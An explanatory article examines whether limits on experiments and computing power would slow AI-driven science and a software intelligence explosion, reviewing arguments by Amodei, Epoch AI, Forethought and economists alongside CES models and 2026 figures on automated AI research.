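# Do experiments limit AI-driven science? The debate between Epoch AI, Forethought and economists

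## What does it mean for experiments to limit AI-driven science?

Scientific research requires cognitive labour, which is the thinking that people or AI systems do to form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret results. It also requires running the experiments, on a computer, at a laboratory bench or with patients. AI systems now do a growing part of the cognitive labour, and their developers can run many copies of them at once. An experiment bottleneck exists when the number of experiments that researchers can run limits the pace of research, however much cognitive labour is available. Economists, forecasters and AI developers disagree about how tight this limit is and where it applies.

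### Amodei's question

Much of the recent debate goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks how much faster science would go with such a system.

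Amodei approaches this question through the economic concept of marginal returns. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot adds very little. Amodei proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

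Amodei's essay lists five factors that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. The outside world moves at its own speed; cells, for example, take time to grow. Data may be missing. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today. Laws and habits also slow progress, including the legal requirements on clinical trials. The fifth factor is the laws of physics. The speed of the world and the lack of data bear most directly on experiments. Amodei illustrates the lack of data with particle physics, where physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

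Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes such delays as a sign that talent was scarcer than laboratory time. One late discovery cannot show how often this is true, though, and Amodei offers his whole framework as a guess. In it, other inputs severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but intelligence then provides ways around many of them, such as cell-culture methods that replace experiments on live animals.

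### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that experiments will hold back AI-driven progress may mean that experiments limit research on AI itself, that they limit the other sciences, or that slow parts of the economy limit the value of any discovery. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another.

To learn whether a change to a model's design or training helps, AI researchers usually have to train a model with the change and compare the result. Experimental compute is the computing power that an AI developer uses for such experiments, as opposed to training its final models or serving users. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments. Whether this shortage would hold back research matters for the prospect of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress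 keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software, with no additional chips. However, progress itself can loosen the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

In other sciences, experiments take time, equipment and patients. Growing cells can take days or weeks, Amodei writes, while animal experiments can take months and human ones often take years. A single project can involve many such steps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) gives the example of designing a cancer drug. Researchers may start by identifying a mutation that drives the cancer, and then work out the structure and function of the protein involved. They also need to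 know how chemical changes to that protein alter its activity, which may require electron microscopes and mass spectrometers. Then they look for a compound that disrupts the cancer's pathway strongly enough and with few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. An AI system can shorten some of these steps a great deal, but many depend on the results of earlier ones, and a trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner. More money lets researchers run more trials at the same time, but it does much less to speed up trials that have to run one after another.

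The claim about the economy concerns what happens after a discovery. Somebody must build the factory, obtain the permit, train the staff and persuade customers before the discovery raises living standards, and large parts of the economy may change little in the meantime. Nuclear power and supersonic flight work well, but Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced their effect. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away* that speaking of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Jones uses the term "double bottlenecks" for the case where slow tasks hold back research and further bottlenecks then limit AI's effect on the whole economy.

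Someone can hold one of these views without the others. AI software could improve a thousandfold inside a data centre while a drug trial takes as long as before. Or chips could hold back AI research while the economy still grows very fast because AI systems have taken over ordinary jobs. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* predicted something close to this second combination in 2025.

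### A formula with two inputs

Much of the disagreement comes down to how well thinking can stand in for experiments, and economists have a standard formula for questions of this kind. The CES function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution") gives the output that two inputs produce together. Economists commonly use it for workers and machines. For research it becomes:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

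L is the amount of cognitive labour, K is the number of experiments, and Y is the pace of research, measured as progress per year. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments count relative to cognitive labour. Setting today's K and L to 1 makes today's Y equal to 1 as well. An L of 10 then means ten times today's cognitive labour, and a Y of 2 means twice today's pace of research.

The exponent ρ, the substitution parameter, largely determines how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and thinking replaces experiments at a fixed rate. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the inputs are substitutes, and research would slow down without experiments but carry on. When ρ is below zero, they are complements, and research stops without experiments. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the scarcer input alone determines the outcome, much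 as in an air force where every plane needs one pilot.

Economists often express the same property as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thinking, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by about σ per cent. The two are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1, and σ = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0. A ρ of −0.4 converts to a σ of about 0.71.

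The case that matters for AI is the one where thinking (L) grows enormously and experiments (K) do not grow. With K fixed at 1, the formula becomes Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, leaving only α inside the brackets, so output can never exceed α^(1/ρ). For α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, this ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even an unlimited supply of researchers would make research less than six times as fast as it is today.

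At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the expression it approaches as ρ nears 0, Y = K^α L^(1 − α), called the Cobb–Douglas function. With α = 0.5 and K = 1, output is the square root of L, which rises more and more slowly as L grows but has no ceiling. The table compares these two cases with one in between, again for α = 0.5 and K = 1.

| Cognitive labour (L) | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.1 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
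|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

In the top row, ten times as much thinking speeds research up by a factor of 2.4 in one case and 3.2 in the other, a gap that would be hard to detect in practice. Yet the first kind of research can never become six times as fast, while the second can accelerate indefinitely. A modest speed-up is therefore weak evidence of whether a ceiling exists or where it lies.

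In the formula, Amodei's marginal return to intelligence corresponds to how much research speeds up when thinking grows by 1%. At ρ = −0.4 and today's inputs, the speedup is 0.5%. Once thinking has grown a hundredfold, it is only about 0.14%.

The value −0.4 comes from a study of US manufacturing. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research itself and pointed to work by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Forethought converts this to a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. (Without rounding, σ = 0.7 gives a ρ of −0.43 and a ceiling of 5.0.) The ceiling is more sensitive to ρ near zero. It is 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 32 at ρ = −0.2. The weight α gets less attention but also affects the ceiling. If experiments had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would be about 20.

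Each of these ceilings assumes a fixed number of experiments, K. Doubling K doubles the ceiling, so a developer can raise it by buying more chips or finding a way to test ideas with less computing power. The formula also treats ten trials run at the same time the same as ten run in sequence, although the sequence may take ten times as long. For that reason, it probably fits AI research, where developers can run many tests in parallel, better than it fits medicine.

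### Who argues what

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote Epoch AI's 2025 article. They focus on the economy, where they expect the automation of ordinary work to matter more than research, but they also argue that a shortage of computing power would probably prevent runaway progress in AI research. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, addresses the claim about AI research and thinks the limit is weaker than figures from manufacturing suggest. Jones, who teaches at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, has a model for any field of research, from software to cancer drugs. It uses many tasks instead of two inputs, and its parameter θ has the same role as ρ. The economist Tyler Cowen focuses on the slow sectors of the economy. Amodei names him among the careful thinkers who have worried that better-than-human intelligence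 might add very little, but doubts that Cowen fully holds that view. A post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), quoted the passage on marginal returns from Amodei's essay in the month the essay appeared.

Erdil and Barnett have since acted on their view by founding a company, Mechanize, with Besiroglu in April 2025. Its aim is to work towards "the full automation of the economy" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *Announcing Mechanize Inc*). Barnett had already left Epoch AI, according to Fortune. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to AI developers, whose models use them to practise tasks such as debugging an application. The founders described the company as a bet that most of AI's value will come from ordinary labour, so they have a commercial stake in one side of the argument.

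Their jobs changed again in 2026. Google completed a deal in September to hire Mechanize staff, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers also moved there. Mechanize has lost its founding team but is expected to continue under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. The summary doesn't name a new employer for Erdil or Barnett.

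## Will AI create more value by doing research or by doing ordinary work?

Leaders of AI companies often describe the benefits of AI as scientific, and Erdil and Barnett began their 2025 article for Epoch AI with three examples. Amodei's essay describes five ways AI could do good, three of which Erdil and Barnett count as research: biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has spoken of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI compared AI to the transistor, which spread into every part of the economy, but still expected AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett took these statements as evidence of a popular view that AI will change the economy mainly through research, which they thought was very likely wrong. They inferred this view partly from what the leaders left out, faulting Amodei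 and Hassabis for not describing growth from AI that does ordinary jobs.

Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. But they dispute that research would be the most valuable use of AI. An AI system that could do everything a scientist does could also do most other jobs, and they expect those jobs to produce more growth and income. If they are right, an experiment bottleneck would limit only the smaller part of AI's contribution to the economy.

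### How much growth comes from research

Their main evidence is a growth account, which divides an economy's growth among its causes. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, rises when workers have more equipment and buildings, which economists call capital deepening. It also rises with total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour or capital does not explain. New technology contributes to total factor productivity, but so do better management and skills learned on the job.

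| US growth, 1988 to 2022 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.9 |
| Capital deepening | about half of the 1.9 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.8 |
| Private research (part of the 0.8) | 0.2 |
| Public research (part of the 0.8) | 0.2 |

The figure for private research comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For public research, Erdil and Barnett used a 2023 study by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who attributed about a quarter of total factor productivity growth to it. Private and public research together contribute 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20%.

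The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and capital deepening contributes about five times as much to growth as private research. Erdil and Barnett note that this comparison assumes equally steep diminishing returns to both kinds of spending.

Erdil and Barnett also compare the elasticity of output for labour and research, meaning the percentage by which output rises when each input grows by 1%. They put the elasticity for labour in the US economy at about 0.6, probably around five times the figure for research, which would therefore be about 0.12. At these values, 10% more labour would raise output by about 6%, and 10% more research would raise it by just over 1%. They concede that the research figure could be higher. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed that research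 drives all growth in total factor productivity, and their parameters imply an elasticity of about 0.3. Erdil and Barnett call this assumption unsupported and add that 0.3 is still only half the figure for labour.

However, 1% of all labour is far more work than 1% of research labour. By Erdil and Barnett's estimate, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If 20 times the spending brings only five times the gain, the next dollar of labour adds about four times as much output in research as elsewhere. With the elasticity of 0.3, it adds ten times as much.

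If AI then supplied a very large new workforce and both elasticities stayed the same, maximising output would mean putting about a sixth of all labour into research at an elasticity of 0.12, or a third at 0.3. The share today is about a twentieth. Most AI workers would still do ordinary jobs, as Erdil and Barnett expect, but the first ones would add more value in research. This arithmetic is rough because the research elasticity covers equipment as well as people, and extra researchers would add less if they had to wait for experiments.

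Most of the benefit of a company's research goes to others, so the company may earn more by using AI for ordinary tasks even where research would do society more good. Erdil and Barnett also expect ordinary automation to lead to further growth, because a much larger economy could reinvest its output in capital and become more productive through experience. They think growth could eventually reach ten times today's rate or more.

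### What the growth account may miss

A discovery often raises productivity at firms that had no part in it. If growth accounts record some of these spillovers as better management or the spread of know-how, they understate the contribution of research. Erdil and Barnett consider this possible, but they doubt that research explains most of the growth in total factor productivity, which varies between places and periods for many reasons besides research.

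Capital deepening poses a related problem, because growth accounting credits all investment to capital, even though companies invest partly because someone has invented a machine worth buying. In the Solow model, a standard model of economic growth, higher productivity attracts investment until each point of total factor productivity growth raises labour productivity by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 points. The 0.4 points from research would then account for almost 0.7 points of labour productivity growth, or 35% of the total. If research also drove all total factor productivity growth, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, its share would be about 70%. Erdil and Barnett's claim that most growth comes from elsewhere would therefore still be true if research's share were 35%, but not if it were 70%.

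Gross domestic product (GDP) also measures some of what people want from research poorly. A cure for a common cancer might add little to GDP, even though patients would value the extra years of life at far more than the price of the treatment. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) acknowledges that GDP may be a poor proxy for what matters. Even if world GDP rose a hundredfold, no one could tell from that figure whether people could travel to the stars or AI could develop bioweapons.

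Erdil and Barnett's article partly answers this. They also expect AI to speed up medical progress, but mainly by automating work outside research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. On this view, the experiment bottleneck is a reason to automate ordinary work, because more laboratories and technicians would allow more experiments. But GDP would still undervalue the cure, regardless of whose work made it possible.

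The growth account covers decades in which researchers were scarce and expensive, so it may be a poor guide to a world in which their work costs almost nothing. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating research, which used to contribute 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, could add at least a few points. But AI would also make ordinary labour cheap. Much then depends on whether research runs short of experiments before ordinary work runs short of buildings, machines and customers, and we can't work that out from past growth shares.

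### Why Erdil and Barnett expected ordinary jobs to go first

Research could still create more value than other work for a while if AI automated it much earlier. Erdil and Barnett thought this unlikely, because scientists do much more than reason. They cited O\*NET, a US database that describes the tasks of about 1,000 occupations.

Epoch AI's article lists 14 tasks for medical scientists from O\*NET. Erdil and Barnett judged that AI could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work. The six included writing journal articles, applying for grants and teaching, but not handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or operating electron microscopes. Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures qualified. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations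 into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex use of a computer, and those that need somebody to be physically present. Erdil and Barnett concluded that much of research involves physical work or the ability to manage long and complex projects.

They therefore forecast that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs, across many industries, before it could fully automate research. Workers would face several disruptive waves of automation before science sped up greatly.

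Some of the labels are debatable. Erdil and Barnett counted advising physicians as abstract reasoning, but not planning and directing studies. More importantly, the article reports labels only for research jobs. Shop assistants also have to be physically present, so the physical side of research does not by itself show that AI will automate research later than shop work. The forecast is also about AI taking over research completely, and AI could speed research up a great deal before then.

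O\*NET is too coarse to track AI research, as Epoch AI's own staff later pointed out in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The closest occupation in the database is computer and information research scientists. The first task listed for it, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho instead listed more than sixty narrower tasks and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

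Unlike medical science, AI research also takes place mostly on computers. For this reason, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that AI may well automate AI research before most other work. The field also has many clear measures of success, and a company that automated it would gain a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's and have more data on it. The paper's co-authors include Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who are describing what their own employers are trying to do. Erdil and Barnett's 2025 article gave a different answer for this field, that a shortage of computing power would probably stop automated AI research from accelerating for long.

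### The forecast in 2026

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

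A more direct measure of automation is how much research AI completes without close guidance. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In March 2026, AI was doing 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August this share had reached 26%. Such work resembles level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

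OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides similar evidence. It reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of time from AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for every workday of human labour. It also reports that researchers' use of agents was growing faster than other teams' use. This compares research with other work directly, but only inside a company that builds AI.

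People still set much of the direction. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

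Erdil and Barnett pointed out in 2025 that decades of better programming tools had not dramatically accelerated science, and they took this as a sign that automating parts of research brings only modest gains. AI research has since sped up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

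Erdil and Barnett expected disruptive waves to come first, but these had not brought mass unemployment to the United States by late 2026. Their prediction that AI would become useful across many kinds of work has fared better. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), of the research group MIT FutureTech, collected more than 17,000 workers' evaluations of how well AI performs over 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. They found little sign of abrupt gains in small groups of tasks. Even so, AI companies seem to have used these abilities in their own research sooner than most employers elsewhere have used them.

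The 2026 figures therefore count against the order of automation that Erdil and Barnett forecast, at least for AI research. The comparison is uneven, because the Anthropic figure measures the share of work done by AI, while unemployment measures people without jobs. Anthropic's researchers still have jobs, and an office where AI did a quarter of the work might not have dismissed anyone either. A fairer test would rate the tasks of accountants or call-centre staff on the same scale as those of AI researchers. Because 26% is only partial automation, ordinary jobs could still be automated before the last research jobs. The original forecast may well hold in medical science, where researchers work with physical samples and microscopes.

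These figures measure how much of the work AI does, so they do not test the other half of the thesis, about where AI's value comes from. A quarter of the work could produce much more or much less than a quarter of the value. The value of AI research is also hard to separate from that of ordinary work, because the main product of AI research is better AI, which customers may then use for ordinary work. Suppose that automated research allows a model that can do bookkeeping to arrive two years earlier. The income would come from bookkeeping, as Erdil and Barnett predict, but for those two years it would exist only because of the research. To divide the credit, an economist would have to estimate how much later the model would have arrived without automated research, which depends on how far AI research can accelerate before it runs short of computing power for experiments.

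## Can AI research speed up without more computing power?

An AI developer that automated its research could run many AI researchers on the chips it already owns. If they made its algorithms more efficient, it could run more of them on the same chips, and so on. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that this loop was about as likely as not to keep accelerating if researchers' effort was the only input. In their 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argued that effort is most likely not the only input, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

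Erdil and Barnett observed that AI had seen both the fastest progress of any software field and the fastest growth in experimental compute, each growing three- to fourfold a year. They took this as evidence that experiments contribute to progress, but accepted that it can't show whether more thinking could have replaced the experiments. To estimate that, they used the σ of 0.7 found in manufacturing. At that value, they wrote, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

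A σ of 0.7 caps the pace of research at about six times today's. Given enough time, research at that pace could still improve software far more than tenfold, and Davidson wrote that he wasn't sure where the tenfold figure came from. Diminishing returns may explain it. In the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of software efficiency roughly halves the percentage rate at which the same research effort improves it further. Once software became about six times as efficient, this effect would cancel out the sixfold speed-up, and software would again improve at today's rate.

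### Is manufacturing a good guide to AI research?

In his April 2025 reply for Forethought, Davidson mostly disputes the value of ρ borrowed from economics. He had been told that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. These estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply cognitive labour many thousands of times. Long-run estimates also tend to be higher than short-run ones. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a newly abundant input. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks, although this assumes they could find the new methods without many slow experiments.

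The economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers rather than making existing workers smarter. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the distinction matters for the formula because a researcher who chooses better experiments, or stops bad ones early, gets more out of the same chips. That is closer to raising K (computing power) than to raising L (labor).

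Davidson also judged values of ρ by the ceilings they imply on the speed of progress. If ρ is −0.3, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about ten times faster than today. He finds this implausible after discussing with AI researchers what so much thinking could do, and he also doubts a ceiling of 30 times. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

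His last argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and an explosion needs only one that avoids the limit. Developers might extrapolate from small experiments or write better software around an existing model. However, a method that needs little compute may stop producing gains early. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient.

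Davidson concluded that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a higher chance, about 50%, but for a weaker outcome, in which the software loop alone keeps progress accelerating at any speed.

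The table shows how much the stronger outcome requires if the number of experiments stays fixed. It assumes that cognitive labour is unlimited from the first day, that research at today's pace would initially triple efficiency each year, and that each doubling of efficiency halves the rate of further improvement.

| ρ | Highest possible pace (today = 1) | Software efficiency after a year (today = 1) |
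|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 7 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 36 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | about 1,100 |
| −0.06 | about 100,000 | about 110,000 |

On these assumptions, a 100,000-fold improvement requires a ρ of about −0.06 or higher, which excludes most of Davidson's range. His probability estimate therefore depends heavily on another of his arguments, that more efficient algorithms let a developer run more experiments on the same chips.

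### What AI developers' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. σ describes how strongly a cost-minimising company's mix of inputs responds to relative prices, so they compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages.

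They first treated raw computing power as the input and found a σ of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. At this σ, halving the relative price of compute would raise compute per employee about sixfold. Compute and labour would be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

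Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, tests that use a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest current training run. Their estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

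The result reverses because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions. A unit of computation became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that a test at near-frontier scale became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. The companies' spending still shifted from wages to compute. When a company spends a growing share of its budget on something, it is probably using it to replace other things if the price is falling, but probably can't replace it if the price is rising.

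Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so once the regression controls for training compute, it can measure only how headcount moved with relative prices.

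The ratio is also in doubt. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took only 10%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is nine units of experiments for each unit of final training, instead of a third of a unit. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because You counted as experimental all training that did not directly affect a released product. An error of the same factor in every year would not change either estimate of σ, but a rise or fall in the ratio over the decade would, and nobody has published the yearly figures.

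The first estimate of σ, 2.58, may also be too high because its price of compute falls only when chips become cheaper. If better algorithms made experiments cheaper too, the true price fell by more, and the same purchases would imply a lower σ.

### What a fixed stock of chips does to the returns

If σ is at least 1, there is no ceiling, but progress can still slow as ideas become harder to find. The outcome then depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. If AI does all the research and thinking is the only input, each doubling of efficiency doubles research input. Progress then accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

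Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for Epoch AI in 2025 from historical data on three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, though only one of the three 90% intervals lies wholly above 1. Using the averages, they calculate that after full automation, with no other bottlenecks, the first doubling of efficiency would take about 4.5 months and each later one about 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, software would be improving ten times as fast as today.

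Ho and Whitfill also modelled compute as a second input that does not grow. They used the Cobb–Douglas function (σ = 1) and gave compute a weight of about two thirds. Economists commonly estimate such weights from shares of spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing a model. Doubling cognitive labour then raises research input by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. This cuts the effective r to a third of its original value, or between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

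This discount on r disappears if efficiency gains multiply experiments as well as researchers, because each doubling of software efficiency then doubles both inputs and therefore total research input. The same holds when ρ is negative, because the ceiling rises in proportion to the number of experiments. The dispute about σ would then matter much less. It would still matter if the computing power needed per experiment fell more slowly than the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, since experiments would gradually become the limit. This could happen because many experiments consist of training models, while AI researchers are trained models already in use, and efficiency may improve at different rates in training and in use.

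### Do useful experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Near-frontier experiments do not multiply in this way. A developer that makes its algorithms twice as efficient will normally use them in its largest training run too. That run and a test at, say, 1% of its size will then each take the same share of the developer's chips as before. As Chan and colleagues note, efficiency gains alone cannot remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for research and training in the same proportion. The developer could instead stop improving its largest model for a while and use the gains to run more tests. It would then have more AI researchers, each needing less computing power, but they would not be more capable.

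Davidson doubts that progress depends on tests of this size. According to Forethought, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over ten years. If algorithmic progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed. This argument is reasonable against a very tight limit but weaker against a moderate one. The number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period, which may have made up for some of the loss. A leading developer could also have kept its own number of such experiments steady while the world's total fell.

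Small tests can replace large ones to the extent that their results hold at larger scale. Researchers can already predict the performance of large training runs from very small ones by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model. If a test at a thousandth of the size is as informative as a full one, a developer can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed multiplier doesn't lift the limit for long, but one that keeps growing would, and that would require AI researchers to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

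Some improvements show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that efficiency in the first stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. A researcher limited to small tests might have rejected some of the most valuable ideas. These results also cast doubt on the estimates of r, which come from years when compute was growing fast. Some of the progress attributed to research in those estimates may have been possible only because models were getting larger.

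Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, call the evidence on compute "mixed" and say that settling the question would require more data. The recent acceleration at Anthropic does not settle it either, because it happened while the world's stock of AI chips was more than tripling each year, and nobody has observed what happens when that stock stops growing.

### The models of 2026

Several models published in 2026 calculate whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration, but most of them leave out the experiment bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress into capability gains, which let AI systems do more research tasks, and efficiency gains, which let them do more work per unit of compute on tasks they already perform. An intelligence explosion needs both, because people remain the bottleneck if AI systems gain no new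 abilities, and the same chips are spread over more tasks if efficiency doesn't improve.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Because the efficiency estimate is so close to 1, an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. It occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Compute in this model means only the chips that run AI researchers, and Tadepalli states that the model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments. Adding an experiment bottleneck would therefore lower the 49%.

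Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask a broader question in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, because in their model a richer economy also pays for more chips and research. In one simple simulation, growth would become infinite within six years if AI fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, they add that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. This threshold assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. With such bottlenecks, explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The paper makes a strong case that growth could accelerate when the supply of chips can grow, but is much less informative about a developer limited to the chips it already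 has.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their condition with what AI developers have reported. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating, that gain must raise research effort by about the same factor, or roughly 15% per point.

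Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A 9% gain for each of those 16 points compounds to roughly a fourfold gain. The researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but also think the gain per point has been rising.

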